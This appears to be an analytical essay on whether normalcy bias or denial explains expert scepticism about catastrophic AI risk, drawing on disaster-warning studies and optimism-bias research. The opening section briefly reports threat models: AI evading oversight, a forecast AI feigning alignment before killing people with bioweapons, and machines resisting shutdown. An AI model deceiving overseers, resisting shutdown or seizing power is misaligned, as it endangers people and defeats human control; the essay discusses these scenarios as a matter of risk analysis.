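# Normalcy bias and denial as explanations of expert judgement about catastrophic technology risks

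## The claim, and what must be true for it to hold

Experts disagree about whether advanced technology, especially artificial intelligence, could cause a catastrophe for all of humanity. Some people who take the danger seriously think the experts who don't are underestimating it, either because those experts expect life to go on as it always has (normalcy bias) or because accepting the danger would be painful or against their interests (denial).

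Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, said that he does not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he does not work on overpopulation on Mars. According to a web post, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), he also reasoned that the problem might arise hundreds or thousands of years from now, and that work on it today would not be productive. In October 2019, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell responded to the Mars remark and many similar replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He introduced the replies as a group as "various forms of denial", but did not apply the label to Ng by name.

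Russell also responded to Ng's argument itself. He wrote that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. Whether that argument is sound doesn't depend on Ng's state of mind. Saying that someone is in denial is a claim about their state of mind, so it needs separate evidence.

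### The risk, and why people call it speculative

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI systems will cause, or help people cause, death or damage on a global scale. Its most extreme form is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some people who warn of extinction mean it literally. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) that he is talking about every human on the planet.

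The proposed routes to catastrophe vary. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) covers a nuclear war that AI sets off, an engineered disease, and "misalignment", in which AI systems act without human authorization or evade oversight. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker quotes and casts doubt on a scenario that combines two of these. In *AI 2027*, a forecast from April 2025, a superintelligent AI waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment, spreads prosperity for a while, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

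"Speculative" describes the kind of evidence behind such scenarios. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by dividing the number of fires by the number of houses. Nobody can do that here, because no AI system has caused a catastrophe of this size and the systems that people fear most do not exist yet. Even the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a committed critic of the sceptics, accepts in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that nobody can run safety tests on future superintelligent systems and that the evidence about them is weaker than the evidence about present ones. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was harsher, telling Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to disproof so that they do not turn into religious arguments.

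Even if the risk is large, people therefore have to estimate it by argument, which leaves more room than counting does for bias in either direction.

### Four words that people use as if they were one

Normalcy bias, a term from disaster research, means underestimating how likely or disruptive a disaster is because one expects things to go on as usual. The less well-known abnormalcy bias means underestimating people's ability to cope with a disaster. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) makes a similar complaint about people worried about AI, writing that they constantly sell humanity short.

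The other three terms all describe people being influenced by what they want. Motivated reasoning means gathering or weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants to reach. Denial means rejecting a threat, or declining to think about it, because accepting it would be painful or have unwelcome consequences. Information avoidance means choosing not to learn something available and relevant because it may be unwelcome.

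Suppose a researcher owns stock in an AI company, and a new report describes dangerous behaviour in that company's models. If she doesn't read the report because she would rather not know, that is information avoidance. If she reads it and looks for flaws that she would have forgiven in a reassuring report, that is motivated reasoning. If she finds no flaws but pushes the matter out of her mind anyway, that is denial. If she assumes the trouble will pass because trouble with new software always has, that is normalcy bias, which doesn't depend on her having a stake in the answer.

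The distinction is less clear in real cases. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern deep learning, told the reporter Sharon Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that people do not let certain thoughts arise if those thoughts threaten their picture of who they are. He said he had kept out such thoughts about his own AI research until he began to think about his children's future. Bengio called this motivated cognition. In the terms above it is closer to denial, because he never got as far as weighing the thought.

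The distinction matters because a bias with a motive should produce a different pattern of risk estimates from a bias without one. Yampolskiy points to researchers' salaries, reputations, funding and stock options. If those interests drive the low estimates, the experts with the most at stake should give the lowest ones. That would be an affiliation effect, meaning a difference in experts' risk judgements that varies with who employs or funds them. Normalcy bias gives no reason to expect that pattern, since a tenured philosopher with no shares should be as prone to it as the founder of a laboratory.

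### A wrong probability, and a right one that changes nothing

"Underweighting" a risk can mean giving it either a lower probability or less influence on decisions than the available evidence warrants, and a person can do one without the other. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at one in a thousand may still want a huge research effort to prevent it, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 8.3 billion people is an expected loss of 8.3 million. Conversely, Marcus quotes Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, so Hubinger does see the danger, whether or not he gives it enough influence on his decisions.

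Yampolskiy counts people who accept a risk and fail to act on it as implicit deniers. The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* compares the public to a smoker who knows about the harm and lights up anyway. Both describe something real, but neither gives a reason to think that anyone's probability is too low. Nor does staying at work in an AI company have to be irrational. According to Bengio, in Goldman's report, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe that they must remain at the frontier to do any good. A researcher who shares that belief can hold a high estimate and keep her job without contradiction. (Bengio suspects that motivated cognition has a hand in the belief itself, which shows how hard it is to tell a reason from a rationalisation when looking on from outside.)

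Ng's remark is hard to classify as denial. In a passage that Yampolskiy reproduces, Russell distinguishes denial, the view that the problem isn't real, from deflection, the view that it is real but other things matter more. Ng accepted that a problem might arise some day but said that working on it now would not be productive, which is at least as much a claim about priorities as about probability.

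### Four conditions

For normalcy bias or denial to explain why experts give low estimates of catastrophic risk, four things have to be true.

1. The experts' estimates are lower than the evidence warrants.
2. The bias is real in people generally.
3. It operates in experts, and on hazards that are slow, uncertain and technological.
4. It explains the low estimates better than the rival explanations do.

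People who make the accusation usually take the first of these for granted, and it is the hardest to establish. Weather forecasts are easy to check by collecting all the days on which the forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance of rain and counting how many were wet. Estimates of extinction risk can't be checked this way, because extinction has not happened and nobody would be left to check them if it did. Waiting helps only a little. If the next ten years pass without an extinction, a person who had put the risk for that period near zero will have expected that, but so will a person who had put it at 10 per cent, since that estimate still gave survival a 90 per cent chance.

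The condition is also hard to establish because it concerns evidence rather than outcomes. An expert who puts the risk at 2 per cent has not necessarily made a mistake if the catastrophe happens. To show that she underweighted the risk, a critic must say what the evidence warranted, which is the point in dispute. Yampolskiy in effect settles that dispute by defining AI risk denial as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, and the consensus he describes is centred on the AI safety community. Under that definition, an outsider who disagrees about extinction comes close to counting as a denier before anyone has examined her reasons, although he says that "skepticism" is the fairer word where future superintelligence is concerned. His parallel with climate denial is weakest here, because the consensus on climate is based on a long record of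 physical measurement.

The spread of published estimates does not show who is underestimating the risk. *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026) gives figures from 0.38 per cent to 30.5 per cent, but they are for different events and dates. Even when people disagree about the same event, the disagreement shows only that some of them are wrong. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the newspaper that forecasts vary so widely because "we are clueless". If she is right, sceptics have no grounds for confidence, but their critics also have no benchmark for calling an estimate too low.

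Forecasts about what AI will be able to do offer a partial check on expert judgement, because they come due all the time. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander cites one of Pinker's. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing at simple problems such as adding one trophy to two, and GPT-4 then solved them easily. A run of misses like that is a reason to trust someone's views on AI progress less. It is only indirect evidence about their views on extinction, since a person can be wrong about how fast AI improves and right that it will not kill everyone.

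The second and third conditions look easier to test, because researchers can study how people respond to warnings and to bad news. But an expert judging AI differs from a householder who hears a flood siren, because she has training and years to think, and will get no warning as clear as a siren. It is also unclear which way a general bias would push her estimate of the risk. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones, and that AI causes great concern because people neither understand it nor feel in control of it. That would make the public's estimates too high. But an engineer who works with AI every day is used to it, so the same tendency could make her estimates too low.

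### The rival explanations

An expert may reach a low number by honestly using the outside view, which means estimating a probability from how often similar things have happened rather than from the details of the case. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they class AI with electricity and the internet as transformative but not different in kind. Russell mocks a crude version of the outside view, on which machines have never killed millions of people and therefore never will. The careful version yields a low probability, not zero, and the dispute is over whether AI belongs in the same class as electricity. This rival explanation is the easiest to confuse with normalcy bias, since both lead people to expect that things will go on much as before. The difference is whether the person has asked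 if this case is like the earlier ones.

Experts may also be unfamiliar with the arguments. Yampolskiy observes that many commentators have not read the literature on AI risk, or have met only weak versions of its arguments, and that expertise in computer vision does not make someone an expert in AI safety. Such a person may well underweight the risk without being biased, because she has been working on something else.

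Experts also disagree about what causes what. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, puts the existential risk close to zero. The French article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026) traces this to his view that the urge to dominate is a product of human evolution and does not follow from intelligence. Russell thinks the urge does not matter, because a machine with almost any objective will resist being switched off so that it can achieve that objective. Pinker holds that every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that each generation of models has improved across the board, and that no one has a good reason to expect the improvement to stop just short of human level. Eric Xing, a professor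 of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that building a virus takes so many steps in exact order that an AI's attempt would more likely fail than succeed. Anyone who agrees with LeCun, Pinker and Xing ought to give a low estimate of the risk. They may be mistaken about viruses or machine goals, but such a mistake is not a symptom of normalcy bias or denial.

Finally, selection effects are patterns that arise from who enters a field or answers a survey, without any change in anyone's judgement. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over his fears about AI, the average level of worry among the remaining staff presumably fell a little, though none had changed their minds. Selection can also raise the average. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who dismisses the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi", told Gulf News that these arguments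 help the leading laboratories recruit certain kinds of people.

### How much a dismissal proves

Suppose an expert calls AI catastrophe far-fetched. How far should that move anyone towards thinking that she is biased? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability that bias drives this expert's view starts at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that 90 per cent of biased experts would call catastrophe far-fetched, as she did, and that 60 per cent of unbiased ones would too. The likelihood ratio is then 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the odds to 1.5 to 4 and the probability of bias to about 27 per cent. If only 10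 per cent of unbiased experts would call catastrophe far-fetched, the ratio would be 9 and the probability would rise to about 69 per cent.

The force of the accusation depends almost entirely on how unbiased experts would talk. Each rival explanation describes a person who would say the same words without normalcy bias or denial. Bad arguments can also have other causes. Russell found that a major report on the future of AI called superhuman robots probably impossible and offered no evidence, and he suspected tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against attack. He may be right, but committees also write careless sentences for more ordinary reasons. Only evidence that bias predicts and the rival explanations don't could shift the odds much, such as estimates that fall as a person's financial stake rises, or experts who turn down free and relevant information because they fear what it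 contains.

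## How people respond to disaster warnings

The term "normalcy bias" comes from research on storm warnings. In *The Warning System*, a report for the US National Weather Service, McLuckie (1973) defined it as people's tendency to "err on the side of normalcy". He wrote that people who hear a warning assume conditions are all right until something proves otherwise, which leaves the burden of proof with whoever issues the warning.

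That definition doesn't require a motive. But the sociologist McLuckie supported it with a passage from the disaster researcher Charles Fritz that describes motivated reasoning. Fritz thought that most people would rather believe they are safe than in danger, and that they seize on anything vague in a warning to keep believing they are safe. It is unfortunate that both ideas share a name, because clear enough evidence should correct a mere assumption that all is well but may not persuade someone who is protecting herself from bad news.

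McLuckie concluded that people first respond to a disaster warning with disbelief. He based this on earlier literature, case histories of warnings and interviews with Weather Service staff, and did not measure the tendency himself. By 1986 the sociologist Thomas Drabek had many more field studies to draw on, and he reached the same conclusion. In 1994 two reserve officers in the Israeli army's mental health service, who had helped to coordinate the agencies that dealt with Gulf War victims, paired normalcy bias with abnormalcy bias. In their account, the professionals who manage disasters and treat victims can expect too little disruption, which is normalcy bias, or too little of the victims, which is abnormalcy bias.

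### Floods and tornadoes

Drabek had seen disbelief first-hand in Denver. *Psychological Consequences of Disaster* (Thompson, 1986), a review of past disasters for clues about nuclear war, describes what happened. A wall of water was heading for the city along the South Platte River, which had not had a major flood for 100 years. Police drove through the suburbs telling residents over loudspeakers that they had 5 to 15 minutes to get to high ground. One woman walked up to a police car and asked which theatre it was at, apparently taking the warning for an advertisement. Drabek and a colleague later studied 278 families, picked at random from about 3,700 that left their homes before the flood, and compared their reactions to different messages.

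| What the message said | Carried on as before | Tried to confirm it | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some areas are flooding or evacuating | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| The river is rising | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| Flood water is coming down the Platte | 29% | 25% | 46% |
| Evacuate | 22% | 18% | 60% |

Many people disbelieve disaster warnings. Even when told to evacuate, 40 per cent carried on as before or looked for confirmation, and people who accepted that a flood was coming still thought it would miss their own house. Up to a third of those who left at once later returned home.

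But the share who left more than doubled as the message went from a vague report to an instruction, which suggests that people were responding to the quality of the evidence. They were also responding to its source. When the media or friends recommended leaving, 60 per cent were sceptical, compared with 22 per cent when the authorities did. The two effects are hard to separate, since a direct order to leave was more likely to come from a police officer. Nobody died, and the time people spent checking did less harm than it might have, because the police gave residents at most 15 minutes at 5:30 p.m. and the water didn't arrive until 8:15.

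A tornado struck Kalamazoo, Michigan, 14 minutes after the sirens sounded. Thompson reports that in 263 interviews, 48 per cent of people said they had sought safety, 22 per cent had tried to confirm the warning by looking outside or turning on the radio or television, and 18 per cent had disregarded it. Thompson doubts that ignorance explains this, because Michigan had 306 tornadoes between 1953 and 1975. But that is only about 13 a year across the state, so nearly every tornado a resident had heard about would have struck somewhere else. Some people were also ignorant of the warning system, since 17 per cent of those who heard the sirens did not know what they meant.

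### Milling in the World Trade Center

Disaster researchers call the habit of asking around before acting "milling." Gizmodo's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias* treats it as the main source of delay in emergencies. According to the article, people usually collect about four opinions before acting, and they keep asking because they want to hear that everything is fine.

Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, see the same behaviour as an ordinary part of making sense of a warning. People have to hear the warning, understand it, believe it and see that it applies to them before they can decide what to do, and they typically repeat these stages whenever they get new information.

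Surveys of people who escaped from the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 give some support to Mileti and Peek. If people mill because they do not think anything serious is happening, those who felt least at risk should have asked the most questions. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* (Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2015) reports the opposite from a survey of 1,139 occupants, in which those who perceived less risk did less to find out what was happening. In another survey, of 803 occupants, those who perceived more risk looked for slightly more information, though only in one of the two towers. So milling does not look like complacency, but it could still be a search for reassurance, since frightened people who wanted comfort would also ask a lot of questions.

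Survivors of the 2001 World Trade Center attack waited an average of six minutes before leaving, and some waited up to half an hour, according to *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a page by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. The page also says that about 1,000 people first shut down their computers or finished other office tasks. PauseAI offers this as an example of normalcy bias, but the evidence is mixed on whether the people who waited had underestimated the danger. In the largest survey that Kinateder and colleagues review, of 1,444 occupants, the odds of leaving with little delay were 3.78 times as high for people who thought the situation serious. In another survey, of 803 occupants, perceived risk had no direct effect on delay.

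Part of that disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions. One team asked people to rate how serious the situation had seemed at first, and another asked them to answer yes or no to whether they had believed other people were in danger of being killed. All the teams also questioned survivors who by then knew that the towers had collapsed, and anyone who waited too long and died could not take part.

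### When staying put is reasonable, and when people run

Low evacuation figures are even harder to interpret when a hazard develops over days. In a telephone survey near Mount St Helens, about 16 days after earthquakes ended the volcano's 123 years of quiet, only two of 173 people had left home. Yet 55 per cent of respondents were hearing four or more reports about the volcano every day, and the researchers concluded, according to Thompson, that people were watching closely because they thought they had time to decide. The evacuation figure alone would have made those who stayed look oblivious. Two days after the survey began, the news media reported that the immediate crisis was over.

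People also leave when nobody has asked them to. Mileti and Peek report that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than ten times as many people evacuated as officials had advised to go, and that 83 per cent of those who left cited confusing and conflicting information as a reason. The ambiguity frightened them, whereas Fritz had expected people to use any ambiguity to reassure themselves. Nautilus describes a similar but smaller case in Carnation, Washington, where a crew accidentally set off the siren for a dam failure. Traffic out of town was at a standstill, and one woman waited in her driveway, thinking she was going to die.

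A theory that people underestimate disasters does not easily explain either case. Three Mile Island is only one accident and can't establish a general rule, but the danger was new, invisible and technological, and in those respects it resembles AI more than a river flood does.

Hiroshima Prefecture's low evacuation rate in 2018 may reflect rational decisions as well as normalcy bias. After a landslide killed 75 people in 2014, the prefecture put great effort into disaster education, and the share of residents who had checked their shelters and evacuation routes rose from 13.2 per cent in 2015 to 57.2 per cent in 2018. Yet when heavy rain came in 2018, only 0.74 per cent of people evacuated. Ohtake (2021), who reports these figures in *Can nudges save lives?*, does not conclude that the rest misjudged the danger. He allows that some may have decided rationally to stay, because evacuating always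 involves a journey, discomfort and a lack of privacy, but helps only if disaster strikes. The evacuation rate also doesn't show how many of the people who stayed lived on dangerous ground.

Ohtake has other explanations for people who should have left but didn't. Present bias leads people to postpone an unpleasant task that they intend to do. Loss aversion leads them to give too much weight to the certain nuisance of a night in a shelter. People also tend to stay at home when their neighbours do. Any of these could affect a resident who accurately estimates the chance of a landslide.

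Ohtake and his colleagues tried out several messages on Hiroshima residents in a questionnaire about an imaginary downpour. Two of them raised people's stated willingness to evacuate. Both pointed out that most past evacuees had left because others around them were leaving, and so the reader's own choice could save or endanger the neighbours. Neither gave any information about how likely a disaster was. If people had been staying at home mainly because they thought a disaster improbable, it is odd that such a message would move them. (It moved only their stated intentions, however, and Hiroshima is a place where over half of residents had looked up a shelter and fewer than one in a hundred went.)

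### Measuring the bias itself

Most of these researchers recorded what people did and inferred what they were thinking. Two Japanese teams came closer to measuring the bias itself. Toyama and Nagamine (2022), in *Is There a Normality Bias in the Spread of COVID-19?*, gave an online questionnaire to 710 adults in Tokyo and concluded that the bias could appear even in an event as drawn out as the pandemic. If that holds up, it removes one objection to applying the idea to AI, which is that normalcy bias occurs only in emergencies that are over in an hour. Miyamura and Tanaka (2016), in *Analysis of Change of Disaster Prevention Awareness in Hidaka City, Hokkaido*, compared a survey from just after the 2011 Japanese earthquake and tsunami with one from 2014, and identified normalcy bias as one thing that had held residents back.

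A questionnaire can show that people feel safe, but judging whether they feel too safe requires knowing the actual risk. Case counts give a rough estimate of the risk of infection in Tokyo, but there is no comparable data for AI catastrophe.

Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, argues more radically that the bias is not strong while people are facing an alert, and that it takes shape afterwards, when they try to make sense of what happened. If a man stays at home through nine rainstorms because the hillside has always held, nobody calls him biased. If the hillside gives way in the tenth, the same reasoning becomes an example of normalcy bias. This does not prove that he reasoned well, but it does mean that collections of disaster stories will contain a lot of apparent bias whatever people were thinking at the time, because they leave out the storms in which staying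 at home worked out. With AI, no such disaster has happened yet, so a critic who sees normalcy bias in the experts' calm has to assume that one will.

### The 70 per cent that became 80

A 2013 Gizmodo article says that about 70 per cent of people in a disaster show normalcy bias, while 10 to 15 per cent "freak out" and another 10 to 15 per cent act appropriately. The article lists several sources at the end but does not tie the figure to any of them. A widely used online encyclopedia now gives the figure as 80 per cent, citing Gizmodo. PauseAI repeats the 80 per cent figure and adds that the same thing is happening with AI.

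The number probably comes from psychiatric research on a different subject, how people react during and after a disaster. In 1951 J. S. Tyhurst, in *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster*, divided these reactions into a period of impact, a period of recoil and a posttraumatic period. Field studies conducted during a disaster are rare, and *Military Psychiatry and Disasters* calls Tyhurst's the most notable. He estimated that a majority of victims were stunned and bewildered. In 1974 two reviewers, Kinston and Rosser, used a scheme that built on his phases and estimated that roughly three-quarters were stunned. They thought that another 12 to 25 per cent of the population would be tense but able to cope, and that a further 12 to 25 per cent would behave in grossly inappropriate ways.

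That is very close to Gizmodo's split, although no citation connects the two. The reported finding that at least 70 per cent of World Trade Center survivors spoke with someone else before leaving may also have contributed. *Be aware of gap between recognition and action to improve disaster preparedness*, a Japanese Red Cross Society article about normalcy bias, shows how easily the ideas merge when it says that 70 to 80 per cent of people confronted with a disaster "will get stunned".

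Being stunned by a disaster is different from underestimating its risk. Kinston and Rosser described people who had become docile, indecisive and emotionally flat after a disaster struck them. A woman who sits motionless in the ruins of her house knows there has been an earthquake. Normalcy bias, if it operates, does so before the disaster, when the warning could still be false.

The 80 per cent figure in PauseAI's argument is doubtful even as an estimate of how many disaster victims are stunned. *Phases of Traumatic Stress Reactions in a Disaster*, a later guide, says that most people respond appropriately during the impact and only some are stunned. The figure is not an estimate of how many people underestimate a danger, let alone how many AI researchers do.

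### One real alarm in twenty

Disbelief can also be accurate. In an office where one fire alarm in twenty is real, an employee who hears the bell and thinks "probably nothing" will be right 19 times out of 20. If he estimates a 5 per cent chance of fire, the record supports his estimate.

He should probably leave anyway. If staying at his desk during a real fire carries a 1 in 100 chance of death, then ignoring any one alarm carries a risk of

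1/20 × 1/100 = 1/2,000

and he can avoid it by standing outside for ten minutes. Most people would accept that trade. The general rule is to act when the probability of the harm, multiplied by the loss that acting would prevent, is greater than the cost of acting.

Now suppose that he looks into the corridor first, and that he would see smoke in 80 per cent of real fires and 2 per cent of false alarms. If he sees smoke, Bayes' rule raises the probability of fire from 5 per cent to about 68 per cent. If he sees none, it falls to about 1 per cent. He learns a lot in a few seconds. Canvassing four colleagues would take longer, and in a fast fire the delay could do him more harm than their opinions would do good. Near a volcano that has been trembling for weeks, checking the news four times a day takes almost no time by comparison. Whether milling is sensible depends on how fast the hazard moves,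 which the person milling often doesn't know.

People can also be harmed by learning correctly from false alarms. Thompson notes that observers of the 1985 cyclone in Bangladesh attributed the heavy casualties to people's unwillingness to heed warnings that had proved unreliable before. McLuckie thought this weaker public response was the most important harm of warning too often. But warning less often is also dangerous. Kinateder and colleagues compare fire cues to signals in noise, which implies that people who demand stronger evidence before treating a cue as real will have fewer false alarms but miss more fires.

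A man who stays at his desk during a fire alarm may believe that there is a 5 per cent chance of fire and not want to take the stairs, or he may believe that the chance is one in a thousand because there has never been a fire on his floor. He has normalcy bias only in the second case. Evacuation counts don't distinguish between these cases, so it is hard to use them to explain the probabilities that experts give.

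### From householders to experts

One of the best-supported findings is that people can expect a disaster and still believe that it will spare them. Thompson reports a survey of 302 people in earthquake zones on the west coast of the United States. Of these, 96 per cent expected future earthquakes, but few believed that they would suffer damage themselves, and only 7.5 per cent had bought insurance or strengthened their homes. The families in Denver also believed that their own houses were safe. Experts on extinction cannot make this exception for themselves, because a hazard that killed everyone would kill them too. A researcher might still tell herself that AI will not kill everyone, but she would be making a mistake about the hazard itself, and these surveys provide much less evidence about that kind of mistake.

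The employee in the office also had past alarms to learn from. PauseAI concedes that every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong, and that it is natural for people to group AI warnings with those predictions. This is the outside view in its simplest form. But a list of failed extinction predictions is poorer evidence than a record of twenty fire alarms, because no one would be alive to record a correct extinction prediction, while the employee could survive a real fire and count it.

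Experts also differ from householders because they help decide whether to issue a warning. McLuckie found that officials in a number of disasters had hesitated dangerously over this decision. He attributed their hesitation to uncertain forecasts, the expense of preparation and the embarrassment of a false alarm, not to normalcy bias. An AI researcher who keeps a worry to herself may be making the same calculation. Studies of how professionals treat near misses, or of what they believed before accidents such as Fukushima, are a better way to find out whether they misjudge their own hazards than extrapolating from families in a flood.

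Surveys show that disaster professionals make the opposite error and expect more panic than occurs. Research on past disasters has found that most people behave rationally and help each other, and that mass panic is rare. In early 2024, Alkalai Tavori and Adini questioned 516 Israeli first responders and 504 members of the public for *Unraveling myths*. They found that 90.1 per cent of the first responders believed panic is common in disasters, compared with 83.7 per cent of the public, even though 69 per cent of the responders had direct experience of a disaster and most had recent training. The responders were recruited through a chain of personal contacts, so the sample may not be typical. Their belief is close to abnormalcy bias. An official who expects people to panic has a reason to delay or soften a warning, and the people who receive it will then look calmer than the danger justifies.

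## Experiments on unwelcome information

An observer can't tell whether a resident who ignores a flood siren thinks the water will miss her house or only wants to think so. In a laboratory, researchers can give some volunteers a reason to want a conclusion to be true and others a reason to want it to be false, then compare what the two groups believe.

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed several decades of this work and concluded that people who want to believe something look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and believe it only if they find one. But what they want to believe affects the search. A student who hopes to do well remembers her good marks more readily than her bad ones, and doesn't notice that she could have argued the opposite if she had hoped for it.

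In some of the experiments that Kunda describes, researchers led volunteers to think that either extraversion or introversion helps people succeed academically. The volunteers then rated themselves higher on that trait and were quicker to recall times when they had shown it. But extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers agreed to describe a boring task as a lot of fun. When they later gave their own opinion of it on a scale from −5 to 5, their average rating was 1.35, compared with about −0.45 among people who had not been asked to describe it that way. Their ratings were still much less favourable than what they had said aloud.

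People's wishes influence their beliefs, but not by much when the facts contradict them. The influence is greater when the question is vague. For example, people are more likely to rate themselves above average on a trait they can define to suit themselves, such as sensitivity, and less likely to do so when researchers supply the definition. The question of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe is very vague, so a researcher who wants a low answer can find a respectable argument for one, as can a campaigner who wants a high answer.

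Kunda also reviews experiments on people who want to be accurate. Volunteers who expected to defend their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and stereotypes. This is encouraging for experts, who regularly have to defend their views. However, in the experiments that varied the timing, the expectation helped only if volunteers had it before they saw the evidence. Most AI researchers had been thinking about AI for years before anyone asked them to defend a probability of extinction. Wanting to be accurate also did not reduce some errors, including hindsight bias, because people can't correct a mistake if they don't know a better method.

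### A test strip that never changed colour

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published an experiment in which students tested their own saliva for an enzyme deficiency. Ditto and Lopez had invented the deficiency, and the test strip was ordinary yellow paper that never changed colour. They told some students that the strip would turn green if they were healthy, and others that it would turn green if they had the deficiency. An unchanged strip was bad news for the first group and good news for the second. Students who got the bad news took longer to accept that the test was finished and were more likely to repeat it.

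Someone with no feelings about the result might also repeat the test only after a bad one, although this looks like motivated reasoning. Suppose that 1 person in 100 has the deficiency and that the strip gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. After a bad result, the chance of having the deficiency is only about 8 per cent, so the strip is probably wrong and it makes sense to repeat the test. After a good result, the chance is about 0.1 per cent, so it doesn't make sense to repeat it.

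Kunda recounts that critics made the same complaint about the whole field in the 1970s. They pointed out that people might draw flattering conclusions because those conclusions fitted their existing beliefs, and that no experiment had ruled this out. The complaint applies to AI experts too. A researcher who has watched AI programs fail for 20 years will look harder at a paper reporting a dangerous new ability than at one reporting another failure, whatever she hopes is true.

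### Good and bad news about one's own future

Psychologists used to measure optimism by asking people to compare their own prospects with the average person's, and most people said they were less likely than average to suffer a misfortune. But if a disease strikes 10 people in 100, the other 90 are safer than average in the sense that they will never get it, and the better people can tell which group they are in, the more of them will correctly say they are safer. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* reports simulations in which unbiased people look optimistic on this kind of measure, and the rarer the misfortune, the more optimistic they look. The Americans who expected an earthquake but no damage to their own homes may likewise not have been biased, since an earthquake spares many of the homes in its region.

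In 2011 Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Ray Dolan introduced a method that did not depend on this comparison. People estimate their own chance of suffering each of a long list of misfortunes, see how often each one happens to people like them, and then estimate again (Marks and Baines, 2017, *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*). Sharot and her colleagues tested 19 people in a brain scanner and found that they changed their estimates more when the figure was better than they had expected than when it was worse. If people learn this way, they could hear equal amounts of good and bad news and still end up too hopeful.

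In 2016 Punit Shah and colleagues objected that the method would make perfectly rational people look optimistic. They explained to Neuroskeptic (2016), in *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?*, a blog post for *Discover* magazine, that a fall in heart attack risk from 45 to 30 per cent is a drop of a third, while a rise from 15 to 30 per cent is a doubling. The method treats both as a change of 15 points. The difference matters because people know things about themselves that the average leaves out, such as a family history of heart attacks, which multiplies the risk by about 1.6.

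In a hypothetical example, the average risk of an illness is 30 per cent. This is good news for people who had thought the average was 40 per cent and equally bad news for people who had thought it was 20 per cent. Everyone uses Bayes' rule to adjust the average risk, with a likelihood ratio that reflects what they know about themselves.

| Likelihood ratio | Own risk after good news | Own risk after bad news |
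| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (safer than average) | 25.0% → 17.6%, a change of 7.4 points | 11.1% → 17.6%, a change of 6.5 points |
| 1 (average) | 40% → 30%, a change of 10 points | 20% → 30%, a change of 10 points |
| 2 (less safe than average) | 57.1% → 46.2%, a change of 11.0 points | 33.3% → 46.2%, a change of 12.8 points |

Everyone in the table follows the same rule, but people who rightly think they are safer than average seem optimistic, and those who rightly think they are less safe seem pessimistic.

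The method can also misclassify news. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, a reply to Shah and colleagues, give the example of a person who puts her own chance of being robbed at 10 per cent and the average at 40 per cent, then learns that the average is 30 per cent. The usual method counts this as bad news because 30 per cent is higher than her own estimate. But she has learned that robbery is rarer than she thought, so by Bayes' rule she should lower her own estimate to about 7 per cent. A researcher would then record her as having moved the wrong way in response to bad news.

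Garrett and Sharot accept that both problems can arise but deny that they explain the results. Two earlier studies had asked people to estimate the average as well as their own risk, so that researchers could sort the news correctly, and the bias was still there. In one of those data sets the mean likelihood ratio was 1.12, close to the value of 1 at which Bayesian reasoners show no bias in either direction. Shah and colleagues had simulated people whose ratios averaged 0.70. (A mean is a poor guide here, however. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 are mirror images, yet their mean is 1.25, and Garrett and Sharot themselves note that people can rate their risks as lower than average overall and still have a mean ratio above 1.)

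### The test with pleasant events

If the asymmetry comes from the arithmetic, it should reverse for pleasant events. The arithmetic is the same for both kinds of event, but a lower figure is good news about robbery and bad news about winning a prize. Shah and colleagues tested this and found the reversal, as people appeared pessimistic about pleasant events.

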